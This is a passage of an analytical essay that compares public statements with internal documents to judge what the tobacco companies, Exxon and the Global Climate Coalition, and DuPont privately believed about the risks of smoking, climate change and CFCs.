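| In the advertisement, January 1954 | In private papers | Writer and year |
|---|---|---|
| There is "no proof" that smoking causes lung cancer | Clinical studies "tend to confirm" a link with heavy smoking | Reynolds chemist, 1953 |
| Health comes before every other consideration | "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it" | Document in Hill & Knowlton's files, 1953 |
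| "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health" | The evidence against smoking is "overwhelming" | Reynolds chemist, 1962 |
| The industry will support research into all phases of the question | "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation" | Philip Morris research director, 1970 |
| The industry will cooperate closely with health authorities | Voluntary agreements with governments are ineffective | Planning paper for a UK-based company, 1989 |

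Only two of these five documents date from 1953. People wrote the others between 8 and 35 years after the advertisement.

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers on smoking and cancer. He concluded that clinical studies supported a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer, and that tobacco probably contained carcinogens, though he called the animal tests "inconclusive". His survey doesn't contradict the advertisement's claim that there was no proof, but if the people who signed for Reynolds shared his view, it does conflict with the sponsors' declared belief that cigarettes were harmless. Teague was summarising published science, so an outside doctor could have found the same evidence in a library.

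Hill & Knowlton's document shows that the advertisement was meant to reassure smokers. Its author wanted to free millions of Americans from "guilty fear" each time they lit a cigarette. But a public relations firm would probably write much the same for a client who thought the charges were false, so the document is weaker evidence of the companies' private beliefs than it seems.

Later documents are more damaging. Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, looked for polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of compounds, in the smoke of Camel cigarettes. In 1956 he wrote that the company needed a way to remove almost all of them because several could cause cancer. By 1962 he judged the evidence challenging the case against cigarettes "scant" and reported that Reynolds had left much of its data unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or material the company might patent. In 1958 a British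 American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in the United States and Canada, inside and outside the industry. He reported that all but one of the people he met believed that smoking causes lung cancer.

The 1954 advertisement did not mention addiction, so the papers on nicotine are relevant to later denials. British American Tobacco researchers noted in 1978 that smokers who switch to a weaker brand inhale more smoke to get the same nicotine. A 1991 Reynolds research report included the line "we are basically in the nicotine business". Company leaders still publicly denied that cigarettes were addictive, and Philip Morris's president compared the habit to a fondness for Gummi Bears. But some private doubt was real. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, Philip Morris scientists argued in a 1995 slide deck that nicotine was only one of several reasons people smoke.

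*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* uses the 1989 planning paper to argue that companies promoted voluntary agreements to keep out binding rules and gain access to governments. The planning paper is evidence of the companies' intentions, but not of their beliefs about cancer.

### From a memo to a company's belief

The US government sued the companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to deceive the public. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*, the historian Allan Brandt testified for the government that doctors around the world had agreed by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, and that the industry had manufactured a controversy. In August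 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had knowingly run a scheme to defraud smokers. She rejected one charge, that they had deliberately chosen not to sell feasible, less hazardous cigarettes.

The courts had to deal with a problem that historians also face in determining what executives knew. A private memo that contradicts a public denial from the same year proves only that somebody in the company disagreed with the denial. One shortcut is the legal doctrine of collective knowledge, which Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) traces to a 1987 case about a bank. Under it, a corporation is treated as knowing everything its employees know between them, even if no single employee knows it all. This may be a sensible rule for liability, since it stops a company from escaping blame by keeping its departments apart. But it can't show what a firm believed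 about a risk, because the combined knowledge may add up to something no director ever thought.

The D.C. Circuit doubted that a company could have a "collective intent" and looked instead at the state of mind of the officers who made, ordered or approved each statement. That is close to asking what the people who run the firm believe. The court allowed a judge to infer an executive's knowledge when company researchers had reached a conclusion, employees had accepted it in memo after memo, and the executive then told the public the opposite. The judge did not need proof that a particular memo had reached the executive. Kessler thought it "absurd to believe" that such senior people did not know.

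In a few cases the evidence was more direct. Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, said on television in 1971 that cigarettes posed no hazard to pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. Cullman may not have believed him. But William Farone, a scientist who joined Philip Morris in 1976 and stayed for 18 years, testified that none of the executives he spoke to disputed the evidence that smoking causes disease, and that they discussed how the company should respond. The company had hired him partly to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which he took as an admission that the existing ones caused disease. A company that doubted the evidence might also have wanted such a cigarette to sell to worried customers, so Farone's conversations are better evidence of what executives believed than his hiring is.

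A single alarmed memo would show much less. Suppose a company employs 20 scientists, and each has a 10% chance of writing such a memo whatever the directors think. The chance that at least one does is about 88%, so a lawyer who searches the files will probably find one even if the directors are not worried. The 1958 report on the North American laboratories avoids part of this problem because its author counted the people who disagreed. Documents sent to a president, or plans that make sense only if the research is right, are better evidence still. The same problem arises with the oil companies' climate research.

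The files are also incomplete. Settlements in 1998 and the federal ruling require the companies to publish documents they hand over in smoking lawsuits. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* notes that they still withhold some, citing legal privilege and trade secrets. Kessler also found that they had suppressed documents. The most damaging papers may therefore be missing. Memos by sincere sceptics may be missing too, because the lawyers who assembled the best-known collections had little reason to include them.

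Although the judgment establishes that the companies deceived the public, it also leaves open how likely each president thought the harm was. A court can find fraud when an executive acts with reckless disregard for whether a statement is true. An executive who deliberately avoided reading the research would meet that standard without believing that cigarettes kill.

The named executives whose knowledge the appeals court described in detail learned about the research, or spoke about it, from the late 1960s onwards. The evidence for what executives believed when the Frank Statement appeared in January 1954 consists of Teague's survey, the planning for the campaign and the companies' obvious interest. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, recalled that many of its officials in 1953 thought the charges were unsubstantiated and would eventually prove false. He had a motive to remember it that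 way, but the claim is plausible for that year. Such a belief became much less plausible as the science developed. The US Surgeon General called heavy smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1957, and his successor's advisory committee published its report in 1964. A company president could therefore have signed the 1954 advertisement sincerely and lied when he repeated it in 1970.

### The companies' defence

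In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that their pledges were not false in 1954 and that they had set up everything they promised. Over 45 years their research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, gave more than $300 million to nearly 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications. Surgeons General cited some of this work in their reports. The companies also emphasized Brandt's cross-examination, in which he acknowledged that their key agreement in December 1953 was "to do good science, independent science".

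This defends the research pledge better than the statement of belief, but it has weaknesses even there. The companies chose the scientific board, and none of its original members was known to think that cigarettes caused disease. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists with grants said their research had anything to do with understanding the relationship between smoking and health. The spending averages under $7 million a year for the whole group. Neither the pledge nor even generous funding would show whether the companies were worried, because an unworried company would pay for research in the hope of clearing its name and a worried one would pay to buy time. Their response to the results is more revealing. Most of the scientists they funded came to believe that smoking caused serious disease, yet the council never accepted that anyone had proved it.

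On the question of knowledge, the companies objected that fraud had not been traced to individuals. Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), an appeal to the Supreme Court by Philip Morris's parent company, asked whether a corporation can intend fraud when there is no evidence that any particular person in it did. R.J. Reynolds (2010) told the Court that nobody had alleged that an individual said something he believed to be false, and that much of the disputed speech was opinion about unsettled science. R.J. Reynolds's first claim is hard to reconcile with Kessler's finding that some company representatives had "willfully" stated things they knew to be untrue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeals in June 2010, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

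### What a reader could have noticed in 1954

A careful reader in 1954 could see without the archive that the advertisement's sponsors could make their promises without meaning them, because they named no penalty for breaking them and nobody outside the industry to judge whether they had. That year a Philip Morris vice president, George Weissman, promised that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought that its product was harmful, but the company itself would decide when that condition was met. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* dates the first court-ordered corrections on television and in newspapers to November 2017, nearly 64 years after the Frank Statement.

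The text also disclosed that its signatories would control the research, since the committee would consist "initially of the undersigned" and the independent scientists would only advise it. The text did not mention that Hill & Knowlton would run the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, as Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports.

Fourteen sponsors signed the Frank Statement, including companies that competed for the same smokers. Their agreement added little to the word of any one of them, because they all wanted cigarettes to look safe, and a company with private doubts would have signed too. Liggett & Myers was the one conspicuous absence, which is hard to interpret because it later joined the campaign. By 1961 one of its internal memos listed cancer-causing and poisonous materials in tobacco, but that does not explain why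 it didn't sign in 1954.

These warning signs justified giving the sponsors' declared belief almost no weight, but they did not show that the sponsors were lying, since honest sceptics could have published the same advertisement with the same weak promises. Readers would have done better to look at the medical evidence instead, and many people seem to have done something like that. In a Gallup poll that same month, 41% of Americans said smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer.

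In 1954, outsiders could not have known about Teague's survey or the agreement on advertising, and no one could have known how the companies would treat their own later research. Over the following decades, outsiders could see that the companies kept calling the question open, which they did for more than forty years as the evidence against cigarettes grew. Sincere doubt was common enough in 1954 that the claim revealed little about the person making it. After 1964, fewer informed people could honestly share that doubt, so each repetition was stronger evidence that the companies' position did not depend on what they had learned.

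## Climate change: the Global Climate Coalition and Exxon's own forecasts

Exxon's scientists left forecasts, which are easier to check than the opinions and plans that make up most of the tobacco archives. From 1977 on, they recorded how much they expected fossil fuels to warm the planet, and researchers have since compared those figures with the warming that occurred. During the 1990s, Exxon also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group that told the public the science was unsettled.

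### The coalition and its public line

In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a congressional hearing that he was 99% confident the world was warming. That year the United Nations formed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the evidence. Companies launched the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 from the offices of the National Association of Manufacturers. *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a report on the coalition's papers by the Climate Investigations Center, a campaign group, puts coal, oil and gas interests at 57% of the membership. Carmakers, railroads, chemical companies and steelmakers also belonged.

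Many oil companies joined the Global Climate Coalition through their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, whose executive vice president, William O'Keefe, later chaired the coalition. The coalition's annual revenue peaked at about $1.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (2015). That is a trivial sum when split among dozens of large companies, so a company did not need strong views about climate science to join.

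In 1994 the coalition published one claim about warming so far and another about future warming. The first was that there was "no evidence of a warming trend that can be traced to man-made emissions". Many honest scientists would have agreed, since the IPCC did not report a discernible human influence until 1995. The second was that there was "no scientific evidence that such a dangerous warming will actually occur", which dismissed forecasts that the members' own scientists had been making for years.

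When the IPCC published its second assessment, the coalition attacked the process behind it. *Broad Consensus or "Scientific Cleansing"?* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) describes a major, organised effort to discredit the chapter on climate science. The coalition sent journalists a memo accusing the panel of "scientific cleansing", and the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, called the allegations "completely unjustified". At a United Nations climate meeting that July, the Climate Investigations Center counted 45 delegates with ties to the coalition, 17 of whom wore the badges of eight other organisations. Anyone who thought those organisations were independent would have counted the same companies several times.

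### The primer of 1995

In December 1995 the coalition's science committee was working on a draft called "Predicting Future Climate Change: A Primer", written by Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist who co-chaired the committee. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes his view that the basis for the greenhouse effect, and for the potential impact of human emissions on climate, "is well established and cannot be denied". Bernstein also reviewed "contrarian theories", such as the idea that changes in the sun explained the warming, and found that they "do not offer convincing arguments against the conventional model". He called the work of two contrarian scientists, Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen, "not convincing", but the coalition's public bulletin for December 1995 cited both men.

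Members then cut the last five pages, which dealt with the contrarians, and the language about scientific consensus. The committee approved a version stating that claims of a significant human impact on climate so far "seem unsubstantiated given the many limitations and uncertainties" in the studies.

A person could believe both versions. A 1982 Exxon briefing estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 1.3 to 3.1°C, but it also stated that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet and that scientists probably wouldn't detect any before 1995. Someone who thought this way could have signed the approved text without lying. The text misled readers because the committee left out its co-chair's views that emissions would affect the climate and that the rival explanations were weak.

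The cuts are better evidence of what people knew than a memo that may have gone unread, because someone had to read those pages to remove them. The committee included staff from Exxon, Texaco, the oil company ARCO and several coal-burning utilities, so advisers to a good part of American industry had access to the case against the contrarians by the end of 1995. But a member who thought Bernstein was wrong would also have wanted the pages removed, and the editing doesn't show that a chief executive saw them. O'Keefe later said that nobody in the coalition denied global warming, and that the doubt was about how well models could project it. That is hard to reconcile with the 1994 publications, though it may well describe what members privately thought. The draft became public only because lawyers obtained it in two lawsuits brought by car dealers, and The New York Times reported on it in 2009.

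### Counting what Exxon wrote

Exxon was a respected sponsor of climate research through much of the 1980s, but by 1990 it was paying for a campaign that questioned the science, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader to skeptic on climate change research*. When journalists published Exxon's old memos in 2015, ExxonMobil (formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999) accused them of picking out damaging lines and told people to read all the documents.

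In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Harvard researchers Supran and Oreskes (2017) sorted 187 documents into four groups and recorded whether each one accepted that humans were warming the planet, doubted it, did both or took no position. The public statements were "advertorials", paid advertisements in The New York Times that looked like opinion articles. One researcher coded all the documents, then both separately coded a random 36 and agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases. They treated doubt that warming was real as reasonable in documents dated up to 1990, and doubt that humans caused it as reasonable in documents dated up to 1995.

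| Type of document | Number | Number taking a position | Accept human-caused warming | Only doubt it, with no excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% | 5% at most |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

The 80% for internal papers depends heavily on the excuse. Without it, 11 of the 18 papers that take a position are mixed, 4 express only doubt and just 3 plainly accept human-caused warming. All but two of the internal papers predate the IPCC's first report in 1990, and they typically describe warming as likely but not yet apparent. They are even less certain about its severity. One from 1989 states that the impacts "could be small and manageable or they could be profound and irreversible". The differences among the four groups on severity were not statistically significant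 by the usual standard (p = 0.11), so the study is firmer evidence about how likely Exxon's staff thought warming was than about how bad they thought it would be. Some private scepticism lasted until at least 2002, when an internal document complained of the IPCC's "all-too-apparent bias" towards playing down uncertainty.

Timing is also a problem. The internal papers date mostly from before 1990 and the advertorials from 1989 to 2004, so comparing them mostly compares earlier private views with later public ones. The peer-reviewed papers are a better match because company scientists published them in the same years as the advertisements. Exxon's principal climate scientist contributed to the 1995 IPCC chapter that found a human influence on climate. Two years later, Mobil told newspaper readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". But the scientific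 papers were public, so the contrast shows that the companies addressed two audiences differently, not that they kept a secret. Farrell and Gibbons's mutual discipline works only if both audiences hear the same message, and few newspaper readers followed climate journals.

### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, Vijay Swarup, replied in the same journal in 2020. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* describes his three complaints. He said the researchers had used Mobil's advertisements from before the merger to show that Exxon contradicted itself, and had examined a tiny share of the advertorials, which Greenpeace had selected. He also cited a review that questioned their coding method. The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign* presents his reply as a point-by-point refutation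 of the researchers' case.

Supran and Oreskes tested the complaint about sampling by searching newspaper archives and examining 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 advertisements from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 28 (72%) expressed doubt. That is somewhat lower than the original 81%, but it still supports the original conclusion.

The point about Mobil is stronger than the researchers allowed, at least as a point about belief. Supran and Oreskes (2020) note in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that they had labelled each advertisement with the right company, and that the merged firm inherited its predecessors' legal and moral responsibility. Responsibility can pass through a merger, but an Exxon memo from 1982 is not evidence of what Mobil's directors thought in 1997. Their better answer is evidence from Mobil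 itself. A 1983 Mobil report described warming of 1.7 to 3.3°C as possible if carbon dioxide doubled, stressed how uncertain this was, and warned that public alarm might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Bernstein, who wrote the 1995 draft, worked for Mobil. After the merger, ExxonMobil ran sceptical advertisements under its own name.

Supran and Oreskes point out that ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, who wrote the critical review, and used the review to defend itself in court. Their own 2017 study received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. Neither fact settles whether the coding was sound. It matters more that, by their account, Swarup did not dispute their findings on any of the 187 documents.

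### Checking the forecasts against the weather

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined the numbers rather than the wording. They found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents, seven of them internal memos (1977 to 1985) and five scientific papers (1985 to 2003). Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16 projections, usually with academic partners. The other four came from outside research that company scientists had passed along.

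The first test compared the projected warming per decade with the warming observed up to 2019. A projection passed if the gap between the two was within the margin of error. But a forecaster can have a good climate model and still miss because emissions grew faster or slower than expected. The second test therefore divided the change in temperature (ΔT) by the change in forcing (ΔF), which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. Multiplying by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives

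implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Suppose a forecaster expected 0.8°C of warming from a forcing of 1.5 W/m², and the world got 0.7°C from a forcing of 1.3 W/m². The forecast was too high because it overestimated the forcing, but the model was right about how much the climate warms for a given forcing, since both pairs of numbers imply about 2.0°C per doubling of CO2.

Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change in temperature. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and the academic and government projections averaged 69%. The forecasts that Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and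 66% on the simpler measure. Two of the three authors disclose that they had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check the old graphs against the temperature record.

Since well before this study, ExxonMobil has defended itself by saying that its researchers "mirrored global understanding" of a developing science. The results support that, and Supran and Oreskes had already accepted in 2017 that it fairly described the company's research and internal papers. If Exxon knew what everybody in the field knew, it was not keeping a secret. But the defence does not justify the advertisements, in which Exxon told readers that the field knew much less.

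The accuracy of the forecasts is also weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because nobody could have known in 1982 that they were accurate, and a director who saw them may have dismissed them. They are evidence of belief only if the people running Exxon saw them and had reason to trust them. Many did see them. The scientist James Black briefed the company's Management Committee in 1977, and the 1982 briefing circulated widely among managers. A 1988 memo set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Like Hill & Knowlton's 1953 document, it shows what the company wanted the public to think but doesn't show what its executives believed.

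As with tobacco, sincere doubt became harder to maintain as the evidence came in. Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 predicted when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation, and their median estimate was the year 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced a detection in 1995. Yet Lee Raymond, who ran Exxon and then ExxonMobil, said in 1999 that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C. Perhaps both men distrusted their own scientists, but by then they would also have had to distrust most other climate scientists.

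### Raising the platforms

A company's engineering decisions may reveal beliefs about risk that it doesn't state publicly. In 1989 Shell announced that it was redesigning a $3 billion North Sea gas platform because global warming would raise the sea level. It added a metre or two to the deck's planned height of 30 metres above the water. In 1996 Mobil's engineers, designing a gas field off Nova Scotia, allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise over the project's 25-year life. A year later, a Mobil advertisement said that scientists could not predict with certainty whether temperatures would rise. The Los Angeles Times, which reported these cases with Columbia University's journalism school, presented them as a two-pronged strategy of doubting climate change in public and preparing for it in private.

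The companies say there was no contradiction. ExxonMobil's spokesman, Alan Jeffers, told the paper that big projects routinely take account of risks "both short-term and long-term, likely and unlikely". A calculation with invented numbers shows how much room this leaves. Suppose raising a deck costs $20 million, and a deck that turns out to be too low will mean $1 billion in damage. The company should raise it if

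probability of the harm > cost of the precaution / loss avoided

which here is 2%. A director who puts the chance of higher seas at 5% and one who puts it at 95% will both pay, so the taller platform rules out only near-certainty that nothing will happen.

The size of a precaution doesn't necessarily show how worried a company was, because engineers plan for bad cases rather than the outcome they think most likely. Mobil's figure of half a metre in 25 years is 20 millimetres a year, several times the average global rate of sea-level rise since then, so it looks like a safety margin. Engineers also don't need a view about the cause of a risk. Shell's offshore staff had watched storms and waves get worse in the late 1980s, and a higher deck protects against bad weather regardless of its cause.

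Regulators also influenced several of these designs, so the spending on them is weaker evidence of what the companies believed than voluntary spending would be. The companies behind Europipe, a gas pipeline from the North Sea to Germany, called climate change a "most uncertain parameter" in 1994 but allowed for it anyway, partly to persuade the German authorities to approve the route. Mobil's consultant in Nova Scotia was preparing an environmental assessment for the Canadian government. By the early 2000s, Canada explicitly required companies to consider climate change.

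The platforms are evidence against the coalition's most categorical statements, because a company that believed there was no evidence of future warming would have had no reason to cite warming when redesigning a $3 billion platform. But they do not show that oil companies privately thought dangerous warming was certain, or even probable. They are compatible with the milder claim in Mobil's advertisement, that the science was too uncertain to justify a costly treaty. Suppose cutting emissions would cost 30% as much as the harm it avoided. A director who put the chance of that harm at 10% could raise every deck and still oppose the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. He would also be weighing his company's costs against harm that would fall largely on other people. The public never heard that reasoning. The coalition told people that uncertainty was a reason to wait, even though its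 members were spending money to protect their own property because of it.

### Leaving

The Climate Investigations Center counts nine companies that left the coalition between 1996 and 2000, five of them oil companies. BP left first, in 1996, followed by Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999. DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, the utility Southern Company and General Motors left after them. The coalition closed in 2002.

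Leaving the coalition looks like stronger evidence of a firm's private beliefs than joining it. Joining required little of a firm, and worried and unworried firms alike stood to lose from limits on emissions. Leaving meant publicly breaking with the other members. Suppose that in an ordinary year 20% of worried members and 5% of unworried ones would leave. A departure then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises an observer's probability that the firm is worried from 50% to 80%. But if the coalition has become an embarrassment and has mostly got what it wanted, perhaps 60% of worried members and 45% of unworried ones would leave. The ratio is then 1.3, and the probability rises only to 57%.

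The later departures are closer to the second case. The association of foreign carmakers in the United States discussed leaving because it thought the coalition's message was that global warming had no scientific basis, and the association's papers show that it also worried about bad publicity. Shell left after opponents had, in the Los Angeles Times' account, effectively derailed the Kyoto agreement. O'Keefe said he recommended closing the coalition because members were "taking a lot of heat" for a job they had already done. A 2001 State Department briefing prepared an official to tell the coalition that the president had rejected Kyoto partly because of its input, so by then a member gave up very little by resigning.

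Ford's stated reason for leaving the coalition did concern its beliefs. In its 2001 climate report, Ford said it had questioned the science in the early 1990s and then "started listening" as scientists came to agree. The coalition blamed Ford's exit on "misinformation by fringe environmental groups." Ford's version is plausible, but any company would want to give that account after changing sides.

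Among the departures from the coalition, BP's is the best evidence because it came before Kyoto, while the policy was still contested and before any other large member had left. Even so, BP said that the time to consider policy was when "the possibility cannot be discounted", without waiting for conclusive proof. It did not say that it now thought dangerous warming probable. A company that shared Mobil's view of the science could have said the same if it thought governments should act on a smaller chance of harm. BP later joined the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition that asked for limits on emissions, so its policy preferences had certainly changed.

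Shell's record shows that coalition membership can be a poor guide to a firm's beliefs. Shell told the public in 1989 that it was raising a platform because of global warming. The Climate Investigations Center lists it among the coalition's founders that same year, while the Los Angeles Times reports that it joined later, by the mid-1990s. On either account, Shell was already accounting for the risk in its own designs while it belonged to a group that cast doubt on that risk, so its exit in 1998 cannot mark when it began to worry.

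## Coalitions that asked for regulation: CFC makers in 1986 and energy firms in 2007

The cigarette makers and the Global Climate Coalition used joint statements to play down dangers. Companies less often ask to be regulated, but two coalitions did. In 1986 American makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, supported international limits on them. In 2007 a group of energy and industrial companies asked Congress to cap greenhouse gas emissions. A company may make such a request because it is worried about the danger, but also because it expects to profit from the law or fears a harsher one.

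### A promise with a condition

Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, make foam and propel aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont officials pledged in 1975 to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

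DuPont did not say how large a threat would count as significant, or who would decide whether the research was credible. A promise like this costs least to a company that expects never to have to keep it. Greenpeace's critical case study, *Du Pont*, quotes the company's chairman in a trade magazine that year calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". If he meant it, he could approve the pledge without expecting DuPont to lose money. DuPont and other chemical companies did put $3–5 million into academic research on the theory, while DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results.

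Consumers began avoiding CFC sprays before the government acted. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, other brands followed, and the government then banned most aerosol uses. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market and had more factories than they needed. Their prices stayed flat in real terms for over a decade. European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments rejected the American approach, so DuPont had seen how a company can suffer when only its own country regulates.

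In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that 16% of the ozone would disappear, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an association of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The pressure eased because the Academy's 1982 and 1983 reports cut the predicted loss to 2–4% and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

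DuPont stopped its preparations when a ban became unlikely, but the scientific forecast improved at the same time. The timing therefore doesn't show whether DuPont was responding only to the prospect of a ban or also to the science.

### The turn of 1986

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review of what rising CFC production would do. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the two scientists found that it would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior management agreed. In September the Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont, which had waited for the Alliance to act, followed.

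DuPont wrote in its statement that current emissions posed "no immediate hazard", but that all the models predicted significant ozone depletion if emissions grew to three to five times their current level. It said it would be "prudent" to limit emissions worldwide because nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. This is close to what its scientists had told management. Readers of the statement would have come away less worried than readers of the internal review, because DuPont also stressed that the uncertainties could take decades to resolve. Still, the gap between the two documents is far smaller than the one between Mobil's climate advertisements and Lenny Bernstein's draft primer.

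The evidence for the internal review is weaker than the tobacco papers in one respect. Maxwell and Briscoe drew on help from DuPont officials and on a Harvard Business School case study, and people who took part in a decision that was later praised have reason to remember it as careful and scientific.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. DuPont supported it but still held that the science justified a limit, not an immediate reduction. The company had wanted 20 to 30 years to switch to substitutes, while the EPA wanted 10.

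Six months later an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the report came out, he and Steed recommended cutting production, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In a book review, *Making of the Ozone Hole*, Abbotts (1990) called the promise "mostly a public relations ploy" because it had no timetable and depended on substitutes becoming available. By that August DuPont had a date for the two most widely used CFCs, the year 2000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

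### What DuPont spent on substitutes

A company that expects to give up a product needs something to replace it, so its research spending is a useful check on what it says. The dollar figures below come from Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005).

| Years | DuPont's public position | Its research on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | It will stop if research shows a significant threat | About $70 million in total |
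| 1980 | It helps organise the Alliance against wider limits | It publishes its findings on possible substitutes |
| 1981–85 | New rules should wait for more research | It ends the programme around 1981 |
| 1986 | It supports international limits | It decides to revive the programme |
| 1987 | It supports the Montreal Protocol | The revived programme continues |
| 1988 | It will phase out CFCs | Over $30 million |
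| 1989 | It is working towards the phase-out | Over $45 million |

The jump in 1988 is mostly inflation. DuPont's $70 million works out at about $14 million a year, and American prices roughly doubled between the late 1970s and 1988. In real terms, DuPont therefore spent about as much in the year it promised to abandon CFCs as in an average year of the late 1970s, when it was telling the public that nobody had detected any ozone loss. Its research spending rose and fell with the chance of a ban, so it is good evidence of what DuPont expected governments to do, but weaker evidence of how dangerous it thought CFCs were.

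European producers suspected that DuPont had changed sides because it had secretly found a substitute. They had some grounds for this, since DuPont identified the leading candidate, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. But a company can know about a chemical long before it can sell it. In Grist (2011), Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, answered the claim by pointing out that any competent chemist could have listed a couple of dozen plausible alternatives as soon as CFCs came under suspicion.

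Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether companies had been hiding a breakthrough. She counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with counts for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patenting was flat before 1987 and then climbed gradually, with a clear increase only from 1989. Companies with finished inventions should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market. Her main estimate is that the treaty increased patents by 400%, although a second method puts the increase at about 135%.

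Her counts cover the whole industry, so DuPont could still have believed it was ahead. But it was certainly taking a risk. In 1988 Steed told the Los Angeles Times (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*) that a promising replacement for a CFC solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont's best candidate to replace CFCs in refrigerators was at least five years from the market.

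### Profiting from limits on your own product

DuPont said it had followed the science. Richard Heckert, its chairman in 1988, recalled that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act", and another official told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to financial motives. CFCs had become a poor business, the substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to take CFCs off the market.

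Even a plain cap on CFCs could raise profits. Suppose a company makes 100 units for $0.95 each, sells them for $1.00, and earns $5. A law then halves production, and buyers will pay $1.50 because a refrigerator needs only a little of the chemical. The company earns $0.55 on each of 50 units, or $27.50. The EPA projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion from the protocol and the shortages it caused. Congress later took back some of that gain with a windfall tax.

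Economists call a related strategy "raising rivals' costs", after a 1983 paper of that name by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A company can profit from a rule that makes its own product more expensive, provided the rule hurts its competitors more. Its gain is

sales it keeps × (rise in price − rise in its own cost) − sales it loses × its old profit per unit

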